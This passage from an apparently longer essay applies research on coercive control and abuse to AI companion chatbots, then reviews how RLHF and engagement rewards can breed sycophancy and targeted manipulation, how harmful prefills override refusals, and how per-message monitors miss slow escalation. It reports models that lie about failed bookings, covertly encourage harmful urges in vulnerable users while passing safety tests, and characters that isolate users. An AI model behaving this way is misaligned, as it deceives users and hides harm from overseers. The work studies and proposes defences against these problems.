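2. She complains that it isn't fair.
3. He tells her again, more sharply, and she starts to scream.
4. He gives up and lets her watch for another half hour.
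5. She stops screaming.

When she screamed, he dropped his demand, and then she stopped screaming. Each of them had made something unpleasant stop, which psychologists call negative reinforcement. The next evening she will probably scream sooner, and he will probably give in sooner. On other evenings he may shout until she gives in, and then he learns that escalating works.

How often a person escalates depends on how often escalation has worked compared with calmer behavior. According to the matching law, which Patterson drew on, people divide their behavior between options in proportion to the rewards each has brought. If screaming has ended three demands for every one that polite asking has ended, the law predicts that the girl will scream in about three quarters of these conflicts.

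*Does Coercive Process Play a Role in Teen Dating Violence?* (Mitnick, Slep and colleagues, 2026) tested the theory on 209 teenage couples in and around New York. The researchers filmed the couples discussing real disagreements, coded each partner's behavior every five seconds, and measured how often one partner backed down right after the other turned hostile. Teenagers whose partners backed down more often were also more aggressive in the relationship, according to questionnaires. But the link was very weak, accounting for 1.7% of the variation in psychological aggression and 2.5% in physical aggression. Answering hostility with hostility was not significantly linked to either.

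The researchers measured everything in one visit, so they couldn't tell whether backing down encouraged the aggression or the teenagers backed down because they already knew their partners were aggressive.

### Kindness between incidents

The best-known account of a violent relationship is the cycle of violence, which the psychologist Lenore Walker proposed in 1979. Tension builds, the man becomes violent, and then he is loving and sorry until the tension returns. In *Battered Women Syndrome and Self-Defense* (1992), Walker adds that during courtship such men are loving almost all the time. The later apologies therefore remind the woman of the man she fell in love with, and she hopes he will come back for good. Walker reports a definite pattern in two-thirds of 1,600 violent incidents that 400 women described to her team.

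The legal scholars Faigman and Wright argue in *The Battered Woman Syndrome in the Age of Science* (1997) that Lenore Walker's data don't support her theory that abuse follows a cycle. Her team found signs of rising tension before 65% of the incidents and loving behavior after 58%, but she didn't report how often the same incident had both. If the two were unrelated, the full cycle would occur in about 38% of cases (0.65 × 0.58), but the true figure could be anywhere from 23% to 58%. The interviewers also knew the theory and recorded their own judgment of whether each phase had occurred. The American advocacy group Futures Without Violence says in *The Cycle of Violence* that the model is no longer widely used.

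The psychologists Donald Dutton and Susan Painter proposed an alternative, traumatic bonding, that doesn't require a fixed order of events. In their theory, a strong attachment forms when one person has much more power than the other and mixes abuse with kindness at irregular intervals. For *Emotional Attachments in Abusive Relationships* (1993), they interviewed 75 women who had recently left abusive partners, 50 of whom had been physically assaulted. Six months later, the women's attachment had fallen by only about 27%. The total amount of abuse, its irregularity and the difference in power together accounted for 55% of the variation in how attached the women still were. Irregularity and shifts in power were among the strongest predictors. In *The Battered Woman Syndrome*, also published in 1993, Dutton and Painter found that irregularity was unrelated to how predictable the abuse was.

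These results come from women's memories of relationships that had ended. A woman who still missed her former partner might have recalled more good days between the bad ones, which would make abuse look more irregular in the most attached group. The study also can't show whether the same pattern holds for women who stayed.

### Control without violence

Evan Stark, a sociologist and forensic social worker, shifted attention from violent incidents to the restrictions that can continue between them. In *Coercive Control* (2019), Stark and Marianne Hester define coercion as the use of force or threats to get a particular response. Control works indirectly, by depriving people of what they need to act independently, exploiting them and setting rules for their daily lives. An abuser may cut off a partner's access to friends, money or transport and demand to know where the partner is. When coercion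 and control occur together, the partner experiences what Stark calls a "condition of unfreedom".

Most cases of coercive control include physical or sexual assault, but Stark and Hester estimate that perhaps as many as a third involve no notable violence. They describe a study of 965 separated couples in Arizona, in which some women reported forced sex, escalating violence or threats to their lives after separating. Of these women, 80% had experienced moderate to high coercive control during the marriage but little or no physical violence. Counting only assaults would have made most of those marriages seem fairly safe.

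The sociologist Michael Johnson distinguishes coercive controlling violence, which is part of a pattern of domination, from situational couple violence, in which particular arguments turn violent. *The Measurement of Domestic Abuse*, an article on the national crime survey for England and Wales, notes that he considers coercive controlling violence the most severe form. A survey that mixes the two could hide a group of relationships in which abuse does escalate.

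### Whether abuse gets worse over time

The Australian Institute of Criminology's *How does domestic violence escalate over time?* (2021) reviewed the research and concluded that escalation seems to be limited to serious or prolific offenders. It also found no agreed definition of escalation. Many researchers have taken it for granted that abuse escalates, an idea the review traces to a 1981 statement that numerous authors repeated.

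*Escalation and Desistance of Wife Assault in Marriage* (1989) was one of the early tests of whether marital violence escalates. Scott Feld and Murray Straus reinterviewed 380 married people a year after they had reported some violence in their marriage. Many husbands had stopped, including many who had often used severe violence. Minor assaults in the first year did predict severe ones in the second, but this could be because minor violence leads to severe violence, because the same men commit both kinds at different times, or because both have a common cause. Similarly, a mild remark that comes before a harsh one in a chat log may not have caused it.

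Later studies found a similar mix of persistence and change:

| Study | Who was followed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Bland and Ariel (2015), in *Targeting Escalation in Reported Domestic Abuse* | People in 36,000 English police records, over about six years | 76% of pairs of victim and offender had no repeat call, and most cases did not escalate |
| *Recovery from depressive symptoms, state anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder in women* | Women abused both physically and psychologically, over three years | Abuse stopped for 36.4%, became only psychological for 51.5% and continued in both forms for 12.1% |
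| *Persistence of Intimate Partner Violence and Its Relationship to HIV Prevention Behaviors* (2026) | 271 gay, bisexual and other sexual minority men in couples, over one year | 55.0% reported no abuse, 30.3% reported it at one or two of three interviews, and 14.8% at all three |

Police records miss much domestic abuse. In one English police area that Stark and Hester discuss, more than 96% of domestic abuse calls led to no conviction or punishment, and a man was no more likely to face a penalty after his fiftieth offense than after his first. A woman who has called several times without result may stop calling even though the abuse continues.

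But the belief that abuse escalates may come partly from studying people who sought help. Suppose that abuse gets worse in 20 of 100 abusive relationships, and that half of the victims in those 20 go to a shelter, compared with a tenth of the other 80. The shelter would then have ten clients whose abuse got worse and eight whose abuse didn't, so more than half of its clients would have experienced escalation, although it happened in only a fifth of the relationships.

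The three-year study suggests that physical violence can decline while psychological abuse continues. Control may also develop separately from violence. Stark and Hester describe interviews with divorcing mothers, a minority of whom said their husbands had constrained them by force. In these marriages, the controlling behavior had begun early and increased over time. The mothers were recalling failed marriages, so their accounts are weaker evidence than repeated interviews would be. Still, control may escalate more often than assaults do, and control is what escalates between Nora and Adrian.

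### Small requests in the laboratory

Psychologists have also studied gradual commitment in people with no history of abuse. In 1966, Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser demonstrated the foot-in-the-door effect by telephoning women in Palo Alto, California, and asking them to let five or six men into their homes for two hours to list their household products. Only 22% of the women who had not been contacted before agreed, compared with 53% of those who had answered a few questions about soap three days earlier.

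In a second experiment, a researcher asked homeowners to put a large, ugly sign about careful driving on their front lawn. Of those who had received no earlier request, 17% agreed, compared with 76% of those who had accepted a tiny sign on the same subject about two weeks before. An earlier request about something else, such as signing a petition to keep California beautiful, raised the rate to almost half. Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who agree to a small request begin to see themselves as the kind of person who does such things.

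The effect is usually much smaller than this. A 1983 review by Arthur Beaman and colleagues found a small average effect, and nearly half of the studies found no effect or the opposite one.

In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, participants believed they were giving electric shocks to a man whenever he made a mistake in a memory test. The shocks increased in 30 small steps of 15 volts, from 15 to 450 volts. The man was an actor and received no shocks. In the study Milgram published in 1963, 26 of 40 men (65%) continued to the maximum because the experimenter told them to go on.

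Jerry Burger repeated part of the procedure in 2009 but stopped everyone at 150 volts, where the actor first demands to be let out. Seventy percent of his participants were ready to continue, compared with 82.5% at the same point in a similar version by Milgram. Burger chose this limit to spare people distress, and because 79% of those who passed it in Milgram's version continued to the end.

The small voltage steps in Milgram's obedience experiments may have made it harder for participants to stop, since a person who has just given a 135-volt shock has no obvious reason to refuse to give 150. However, Milgram never compared small steps with large ones under the same orders. When participants chose the level themselves, nearly all stayed at or below 150 volts even though the same small steps were available, so the steps had little effect without someone asking for the next one.

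Burger and colleagues reported in 2011 that no participant continued after the strongest instruction, that they had no other choice. Milder requests had been more effective, so Adrian might get further by telling Nora he misses her than by giving her orders. In 2020, Gina Perry and colleagues reanalyzed Milgram's unpublished records and found that people who believed the shocks were real had been less likely to obey. Some of the others may have continued because they suspected nobody was being hurt. A user who thinks of a scene as pretend may likewise go further than they would with a real person.

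### What carries over to Nora and Adrian

Adrian's requests grow in small steps. Writing to him when she arrives takes Nora almost no effort, and leaving a dinner early takes only a little more. As in the foot-in-the-door experiments, agreeing once may lead her to see herself as someone who keeps Adrian informed.

The comparison also fits the way their norms shift. Tolmie, Smith and Wilson (2023), in *Understanding Intimate Partner Violence*, explain that coercive control does its damage through many acts, repeated and combined, so a single act can look trivial. None of Adrian's messages would seem alarming on its own. In *Experiences and Impacts of Intimate Partner Violence Against Men in Northern Ireland* (2026), a man abused by a human partner describes what sounds like a later stage of the same process. His partner took his keys and told him he wasn't allowed to go anywhere. Other men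 in that study had to account for where they were at all times.

Adrian mixes warmth and pressure, as in traumatic bonding, when he thanks Nora for coming home and criticizes her friend in the same message. Nora also becomes more isolated, as victims of abuse often do, because every evening she gives up leaves her with fewer people who might question the arrangement. An abusive partner may cut off those people deliberately, but a model could produce the same result by continuing a story in which jealous men dislike their girlfriends' friends.

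### What a model lacks

An abusive partner gains something from control, such as obedience, money, sex or housework. Tolmie and colleagues describe how abusers refine their tactics by trial and error on someone they know intimately. Researchers have not established that a language model has any motive to dominate its user. Adrian's lines can still be controlling and leave Nora worse off. A definition of abuse based on conduct and its effects could therefore cover Adrian, but one based on intent probably could not.

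Coercion theory also applies only to the user's side of the conversation. If Adrian sulks until Nora comes home, his better mood may reward her for giving in. But the model's weights don't change when she gives in, and in the experiments on code and tool calls, feedback in the context had only weak effects. Much of Adrian's persistence may instead come from his own earlier lines, so he might keep making demands even if giving in had never been rewarding for anyone.

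That gives Nora options that a person with an abusive partner doesn't have. If the app allows it, she can delete the line about her friend, have the model write a different one, or start again with a new character. Nobody can erase an abusive partner's memory of past threats. An app with long-term memory, though, may carry some of what she wanted to leave behind into a new chat.

Leaving a role-play is also much safer than leaving an abusive partner. According to Walker, separation is the most dangerous time in a violent relationship, and the danger lasts for at least two years. Stark and Hester cite research in which more than 90% of women who had left an abusive man experienced further abuse from him. Adrian can't follow Nora home, take her children or empty her bank account. But leaving can still be hard. The women whom Dutton and Painter interviewed were still strongly attached to their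 partners six months after they had left, and the participant whose companion threatened suicide was upset although she knew he wasn't real.

Finally, a company controls the companion's behavior. It can make Adrian less jealous for all his users in one update, or charge a subscription for his affection. No outsider has that much power over a human couple, but Tolmie and colleagues argue that police, courts and welfare agencies can help to trap a victim when they respond badly. A support team that ignores reports about a companion might have a similar but milder effect.

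### Compliance as a way to stay safe

People in abusive relationships often comply to avoid something worse, rather than because they agree. Walker writes that battered women may appear fiercely loyal to their partners to keep them calm. For the men in Northern Ireland, "keeping the peace" had become more important than making their own choices. Tolmie and colleagues argue that victims always resist, though they may have to do so secretly when open resistance is too dangerous.

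Terri Friesen, a Māori woman in New Zealand, gave permission for her story to be told. After her baby died in 1989, the police threatened to take her older daughter into state care or send the girl home alone with Friesen's violent partner. Friesen then falsely confessed to shaking the baby. The partner later pleaded guilty, and a court quashed Friesen's conviction in 2018. The Minister of Justice still refused her compensation, partly because her confession seemed credible. He had treated the confession as a statement of what she believed, although she had made it to protect her daughter.

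Chat logs can be misread in the same way, though the stakes are usually far lower. If Nora writes "Of course, I'll come home", she may be enjoying the story, acting from habit or trying to avoid an evening of reproaches. The participant with the jealous companion began calling her boyfriend her best friend when she talked to it, plainly to calm it. A researcher who coded her message only as compliant would miss that motive.

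User compliance is a useful measure of what people write, because the next reply depends on what they write, but it doesn't measure consent or show who is responsible. Patterson called each person in a coercive exchange both "victim and architect". That might describe a tired father and his daughter fairly well, but applying it to a violent relationship puts part of the blame on the partner who is afraid. It would be just as wrong to blame Nora, who didn't design Adrian or decide what he would ask for next.

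### Predictions for chatbots

If these theories hold for companions, they predict several things that researchers could check:

| Prediction | Source of the idea | Evidence from chatbots so far |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing to small requests makes larger ones easier to accept | Foot-in-the-door | Tested with the model, not the user, as the one who gives in |
| An unpredictable mix of warmth and coldness creates more attachment than steady warmth | Traumatic bonding | Users' accounts, but no comparison in the studies described here |
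| Demands return sooner if giving in ends them | Coercion theory | Not tested in role-play; feedback had weak effects in other tasks |
| Control can grow without more violence or sex | Coercive control | Users' accounts, but the week-long app study did not measure control |
| Most relationships do not get steadily worse | Longitudinal studies | Flagged exchanges fell over one week |

The first result is odd because the roles are reversed. In the test by Guo and colleagues, the model gave in more often when a simulated user asked in steps. Freedman and Fraser's explanation involves how people see themselves, whereas a model has learned to continue text, so the result is weak evidence about whether Nora would become easier to persuade.

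To test whether small requests make a larger one easier to accept, researchers could randomly assign adult volunteers to a character who makes a few small, harmless requests over a week or to one who makes none. Both characters would then ask for the same larger favor, such as a half-hour chat at an inconvenient time. If more people agreed in the first group, the small requests would have had that effect. The researchers should also ask people why they agreed, since those who wanted to please the character and those who wanted to avoid its disappointment would have sent the same reply.

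The prediction about attachment is harder to test ethically, because the test would involve treating some people badly on purpose. A mild version could vary only how often a character is warm, without insults or threats, and let people quit at any time. Researchers would then compare how much participants missed each character after the study. They would need to keep the total amount of warmth equal, or they couldn't tell whether people had responded to its irregularity or to getting less of it.

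The moderation tool in the week-long study had no category for coercive control, so it could have passed every message in which Adrian asks where Nora is, whom she is with and when she will be home. Raters could measure such control without an experiment on users by scoring existing transcripts for monitoring, isolation and rules about daily life, and checking whether the scores rise from week to week. They would have to read many messages together, because a question about dinner is controlling only as part of a pattern.

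## How training feeds or weakens the loop

Before Nora opens the app, the company has largely decided how strongly its model will react to her. In *CoMPASS*, some models escalated much more than others with the same simulated users, probably because of differences in post-training. Training directly sets the model's factor in the loop gain. It also affects the user's factor, because Nora replies differently to a message that pleads for an answer than to one that wishes her a nice evening.

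### What ratings and engagement reward

Much of post-training relies on ratings, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two replies to the same message and pick the one they prefer. The company trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, then adjusts the chat model so that its replies score higher. A rater judges a reply as soon as it appears. "I'll miss you tonight" may look warmer than "Enjoy your dinner", but the rating can't account for harm to the user's friendship a month later.

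Companies can also reward engagement, such as how long people talk or whether they return the next day. A line like "Write to me when you get there" would score well by that standard because it makes another message very likely. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that usage-based pricing and retention targets favor more conversation even when less would be better for the user. OpenAI says in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that it does not measure success by time spent or clicks.

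Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on ratings makes a model more sycophantic. In the idealized case,

new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward),

where β is the strength of the training. Suppose every reply that agrees with a user's mistake earns one point more than every reply that corrects it. Training then adds β to the log odds of agreeing. With β = 1, a model that used to agree 30% of the time will agree 54% of the time, and with β = 2, 76%. A model that agreed only 1% of the time would reach just 2.7% with β = 1, so a model that is sure of its answer is hard to spoil this way.

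The same arithmetic would apply to a controlling character if raters preferred his lines. In the earlier worked example, adding 1 to the log odds would reduce the number of lines he needs to reach even odds from about 85 to about 52.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether publicly available reward models favor agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one. For each question, a model wrote 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and the reward models scored them. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. On those questions, generating several replies and keeping the highest-scoring one made agreement more common, and the effect grew with the number of replies. On the other questions, the same procedure made agreement rarer.

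So training on ratings doesn't always feed the loop, and would have weakened it on most of these questions. But these questions had correct answers, while there is no correct amount of jealousy for Adrian, so people who rate role-play have little to judge by except what they enjoy.

### A model trained to please simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed what can happen when users' approval is the main reward. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked with simulated users, who liked some conversations and disliked others. The researchers then trained it to make replies from the liked conversations more likely and replies from the disliked ones less likely. They repeated this with the updated model until approval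 stopped rising.

| Setting | What earned approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like talk | Support for a harmful urge, such as drug use | To encourage the urge |
| Booking a trip | News that the booking had worked | To lie when the booking failed, or to cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice about a risky first step | A good experience after taking it | To leave out the risks |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with even the most extreme views |

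The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds, despite the model's safety training. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters learned it too.

At first, every simulated user rewarded bad behavior. This was unrealistic for therapy-like conversations, where many people value a hard truth, so the researchers split the users into a majority that rewarded good advice and a minority that rewarded encouragement. A language model wrote a background for each user, which made the majority seem independent and the minority seem trusting and reliant on the chatbot. Even when the minority was only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognize them and encourage their harmful urges, while giving everyone else sound advice. The result held when the backgrounds did not describe anyone as gullible.

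Targeting like this is hard to find. An auditor who read conversations with 50 randomly chosen users would have a 36% chance of seeing none of the targeted 2%. The model that targeted these users also scored about the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. When the researchers let a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. They caution that this written reasoning may not reflect how the model arrived at its reply.

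Attempts to fix the problem had mixed results. Williams and colleagues added ordinary safety data to the training, but this did little, even when it made up 75% of the data. In the therapy-like setting, the model remained harmful while its scores on the standard tests improved, which could reassure a developer who relied on those tests.

GPT-4o-mini also read the conversations before each round of training and removed those it considered harmful. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model being trained stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to talk people out of their trips, which GPT-4o-mini was worse at spotting. In the therapy-like and political settings, the model could learn consistently harmful behavior from the borderline conversations that GPT-4o-mini had let through.

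These conversations show a loop that runs through training. Users approve of a reply, the next version of the model produces more replies like it, and approval of those shapes the version after that. This loop is slower than one that grows within a conversation, which these exchanges of one or two turns don't show. Williams and colleagues also tried training on conversations of up to ten turns, but training became unstable and produced no more harm than it did with the shorter ones. They had no real users, and they call the reward in the risky-advice setting unrealistic.

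A companion app would face an added difficulty because a thumbs-up from someone who enjoys Adrian as a story looks the same as one from someone who has stopped seeing friends because of him. A model trained on both could learn to act possessively toward users like either of them.

### Approval from real users

Meta has since trained a model on the approval of real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict the heart reactions that people can leave on replies from the Meta AI chatbot. They combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a randomized test, users talked with one of three versions of the chatbot, which differed only in how much weight the hearts received in training.

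| Weight on hearts | Hearts per 100,000 replies | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 100 | none | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | about 110 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | about 128 | −16% | 2.8% |

The largest gains in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Safety scores fell in both versions trained on hearts. People rarely leave a heart on a refusal, even an appropriate one, so the reward model sometimes gave refusals lower scores. The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, which is not escalation, but the results suggest that training on approval can change a model most in role-play.

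The version with the most weight on hearts also began to say goodbye unprompted, because people often leave a heart at the end of a chat. Rewarding approval can therefore have the opposite effect from rewarding time spent, which would presumably train the model to prolong conversations.

Users can also give higher ratings to conversations that put them at greater risk. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that a chat could distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Severe signs were rare, and even the most common kind, concerning beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But in a separate collection of chats that users had rated, those with moderate or severe signs received a thumbs-up at a higher rate than the baseline. A preference model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless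 replies also sometimes scored the riskier reply higher.

Sharma and colleagues note that people may simply want to hand over some decisions. But some users who sent a partner or relative a message written by Claude came back to say they regretted it instantly. If they had given the draft a thumbs-up when they first read it, that rating would still count in the draft's favor.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company finished the release on April 25 and began to withdraw the update three days later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

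OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so the ratings may not have been the main cause of the sycophancy.

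Like the training, OpenAI's checks before the release relied on users' approval, so an overly agreeable model would pass them. The small group of users who tried the update liked it, and the company had no release test for sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI decided to trust the users' ratings.

### Safeguards in long conversations

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can be less reliable in long conversations, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when someone first mentions suicide, but give an answer that violates its safeguards many messages later. The growing transcript probably comes to outweigh the training, which doesn't itself change during a chat. OpenAI has also said that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional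 dependency.

Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that the company's latest models were over 95% reliable in a new set of difficult long conversations. OpenAI also tested more than 1,000 difficult conversations that suggested emotional reliance on the chatbot, which is closer to Nora's situation. The share of replies that met its standard rose from 50% with the previous GPT-5 model to 97%, or 94% fewer failures. An automated grader produced those figures, while clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o counted only 42% fewer undesirable answers. The baselines differ, but the gap is large enough that the 97% looks optimistic.

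OpenAI then trained ChatGPT to consider earlier signs of danger when interpreting later requests. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses in long test conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. The announcement gives no starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%. The work covered acute danger, which would not include a companion that gradually takes up more of someone's evenings.

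### Learning to begin with a refusal

Safety training can also leave a model unable to turn back once it has begun to comply. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, explain this by autoregressive consistency, the tendency of next-token prediction to carry on a reply in the direction it has already taken. By their formal definition, a model has this property on a set of texts if, for every text and every small number ε, there is a position after which

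P(next token of the text, given everything before it) > 1 − ε.

In the idealized case, the first few words of a reply determine what kind of reply it will be, and the rest is nearly certain. Real models only approximate this. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next token rose steeply over the first few positions and then leveled off well short of certainty, in both refusals and harmful replies.

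A model learns little from tokens it already expects. In basic safety training, developers show the model a harmful request followed by a refusal and raise the probability of each token in the refusal. With the standard training method, the push on a token's score is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. If the first word of the refusal has a probability of 5%, the push is 0.95. Once the reply reads "I'm sorry, but I", the word "can't" may already have a probability of 95%, so the push is only 0.05. Most of the learning therefore goes into the opening, and the model completes the sentence using patterns it had already learned. It will also use those patterns to complete a harmful reply if something gets one started.

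Lyu and colleagues tested this by cutting off a model's refusal at a random point, adding a short piece of a harmful answer and letting the model continue. Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B went on to produce harmful text more than 75% of the time, even though they had started by refusing.

The researchers propose adversarial safety alignment as a remedy. For each refusal, a program tries 32 random interruption points and selects the one where the model most strongly favors the harmful continuation over a new refusal. Training then teaches the model to refuse again from that point. Half of the training objective uses ordinary instructions, to keep the model useful. The table shows how often Llama-2-7B-Chat continued the harmful text after this training, after training on plain refusals, and after an earlier method by Qi and colleagues, which teaches a model to recover from a harmful opening.

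| Training | 25 harmful tokens inside a refusal | 100 harmful tokens inside a refusal | 25 harmful tokens at the start | 100 harmful tokens at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals | 76.6% | 85.8% | 75.3% | 84.3% |
| Recovery from a harmful opening | 18.4% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 20.9% |
| Recovery from the worst of 32 points | 2.7% | 5.9% | 6.5% | 21.2% |

The new method was far better than the earlier one against interruptions and about as good against harmful openings. The exception was Gemma-2-9B, where it failed against openings 13.8% of the time with 25 tokens, compared with 7.1% for the earlier method.

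Lyu and colleagues tested single replies. In a conversation, the model begins a new reply at every turn, and because its safety training is strongest at the start of a reply, each turn should give it another chance to stop. But a character's lines rarely open like a refusal. If Adrian has begun forty replies with a pet name, the next will probably begin with one too, and the model may then be past the point where its safety training has the most effect.

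### What developers could train instead

Activation capping corrects a model while it runs, whereas training can change how the model responds to users. The simplest change is to give user approval less weight. In the Meta experiment, the version with a weight of 0.1 still received about 10% more hearts than the baseline, lost much less helpfulness than the version with a weight of 0.3, and did not produce repeated goodbyes.

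Shapira and colleagues propose a more targeted correction, a penalty λ on replies that agree with a false belief:

corrected reward = reward − λ.

In the example with a one-point advantage for agreement, setting λ = 1 cancels the advantage and the model stays at 30%. The researchers proved that the right penalty prevents the increase while changing the trained model as little as possible, but they did not train a model with it. They cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when a program picked the best of several replies.

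For role-play, the penalty would have to target escalation, because Nora can encourage Adrian without saying anything false. A crude detector would also penalize harmless jealousy and make the fiction dull. The penalty might also make the model less warm. Anderson and colleagues note that users complained when an assistant was too affirming, and again when it turned cold.

Rewards for whole conversations could affect every link in the loop, since each reply's score would depend partly on what came later. Suppose Adrian makes eight possessive remarks in a week and each earns one point of approval. Training on single replies would reinforce them all. If the week also ended with a penalty of 20 because Nora had dropped her friends, the total would be −12. But the total doesn't show which remark led her to drop them, or whether any did. Anderson and colleagues call this a credit-assignment problem.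 They want providers to offer an optional mode that developers train and test for long-term outcomes such as less regret, and they would let users overrule its objections.

There is little evidence for this remedy. Guo and colleagues trained a monitor on whole conversations with little increase in refusals, but it was a separate model. Williams and colleagues couldn't get stable training over ten turns, and they expect manipulation to become more effective as such methods improve. A long-term reward based on engagement would therefore be worse than a short-term one, because it could favor lines that make Nora dependent next month. The judge would also need to assess the effect on Nora rather than the plot, or the model would learn to end every story happily.

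Developers could also train models on examples in which a character has already behaved badly and the next reply leaves the scene or calms it down. This would weaken the link between the model's earlier lines and its next one. Lyu and colleagues' results are encouraging but limited to single replies. In the older many-shot experiments, similar training did little to weaken the effect of further bad examples. OpenAI reported results in long chats, which are closer to real use, but it changed several things at once.

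The main drawback would be interrupted fiction, such as a villain who apologizes in the middle of a threat. To limit this, the training data could include similar scenes that the user had clearly planned as a story, where the right reply continues the scene. The model would then have to learn to tell the two kinds of scene apart, and the difference often wouldn't be visible in Nora's transcript.

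Training characters to set limits while staying in role would affect the same link and the model's reaction to Nora, with less damage to the story. Writers could take transcripts in which Adrian is about to make a demand and have him instead admit that he is jealous, tell her to enjoy her dinner and ask to hear about it tomorrow. None of the 2025 and 2026 studies described here trained a character this way. Models can already do something similar, though, since characters in Deng and colleagues' study turned down sexual requests.

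But a limit set in character can be ambiguous. A user might take Adrian's restraint as part of the romance, and someone in danger needs plain words from outside the story. A fair trial would compare two versions of the same character, one with ordinary training and one trained to set limits in role. Adult volunteers would each talk with one version for several weeks. Raters would score the transcripts for control, and the volunteers would say whether they still liked the story.

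## Limits that act during the conversation

No company can foresee every scene in training, so an app may also need to step in while people are chatting. It can monitor the conversation, change the transcript, repeat its instructions, interrupt the story or end the chat. (Activation capping works at this stage too, but inside the model.)

### How a filter can miss a slow climb

The simplest monitor scores each of the character's messages separately and blocks any that reach a threshold. Suppose it rates Adrian's messages for control from 1 to 10 and blocks those that score 7 or more. Over ten evenings, the score of his most controlling message rises from 2 to 6, and the monitor blocks none of them.

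A monitor that kept a running total would notice the climb. Each evening it adds the new score and subtracts a reference value, and the total never falls below zero:

total(t) = max(0, total(t−1) + score(t) − 3)

The reference value is 3, one point above Adrian's level at the start, and the monitor raises an alarm when the total reaches 6.

| Evening | Adrian's score | Filter that blocks at 7 | Running total |
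|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | passes | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | passes | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | passes | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | passes | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | passes | 1 |
| 6 | 4 | passes | 2 |
| 7 | 5 | passes | 4 |
| 8 | 5 | passes | 6 (alarm) |
| 9 | 6 | passes | 9 |
| 10 | 6 | passes | 12 |

If Adrian had scored 4 every evening, the reference value would be 5 and the total would stay at zero, so this monitor would not flag a steadily jealous character. It also would not flag one who was extremely controlling from the first message, so the app would still need the simple filter.

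*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) formally defines this kind of failure as one in which the conversation as a whole breaks a rule, each turn scores below the filter's threshold, and a score that takes the history into account reaches its own threshold. The paper's monitor is meant for users who pursue something forbidden, and one of its signals is a decline in how often the model refuses. That signal wouldn't help with Adrian, because Adrian has never refused Nora anything.

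They also found a problem with how researchers test such monitors. In one public collection, every gradual attack had three user messages and every direct attack had one, so a program that only counted messages could have told them apart perfectly.

### What current monitors catch

Monitors do much worse on subtle harm than on open abuse. *Do You Feel Comfortable?* (Park, Afroogh and colleagues, 2025) tested them on replies that deepen someone's distress without using toxic language. Each monitor's score was how often it rated a random harmful dialogue as more harmful than a random harmless one, so guessing would score 50%. Llama Guard 3, a widely used safety classifier, scored 59%. The paper's own method, which tracks how likely the model is to use certain emotional words as it writes, scored 67%. It adds only 2–3% to the running time, but it can flag sympathetic replies as harmful, since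 "I understand why you feel hopeless" contains the same dark words as a harmful reply.

*CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li et al., 2026) tested monitors on companion characters. Ten models played companions to simulated users who pressed for a particular harm, such as manipulation or control. On average, 9.8% of one-turn conversations and 28.1% of seven-turn conversations contained the harm. This increase doesn't show escalation, because a longer conversation has more chances to include a harmful reply. In 84% of the seven-turn conversations that contained the harm, it first appeared after the model's opening reply, so a monitor has to check later replies too.

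Two general safety classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, labeled no examples of control or manipulation correctly, even when the researchers gave them definitions. The researchers trained a version of Llama Guard on conversations that had turned harmful, using each one up to the first harmful reply. Its published scores imply that it caught 390 of 528 harmful examples (74%) and wrongly flagged 89 of 329 safe ones (27%). The safe examples were difficult because most ended just before a character misbehaved, so the false alarm rate may be lower in ordinary chats. Another language model assigned the labels, and it agreed closely with human raters.

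A monitor could also check both the user's messages and the model's replies for signs of the loop. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots*, a 2025 feasibility study, uses Claude Opus 4.1 to evaluate each message and each reply together with everything that came before. This would let the monitor detect Nora's apologies as well as Adrian's demands, but it takes a lot of compute. In a chat of 200 messages with 100 words each, a monitor that rereads everything at every message processes about two million words, compared with 20,000 for one that keeps a running total.

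### The Brooks transcripts

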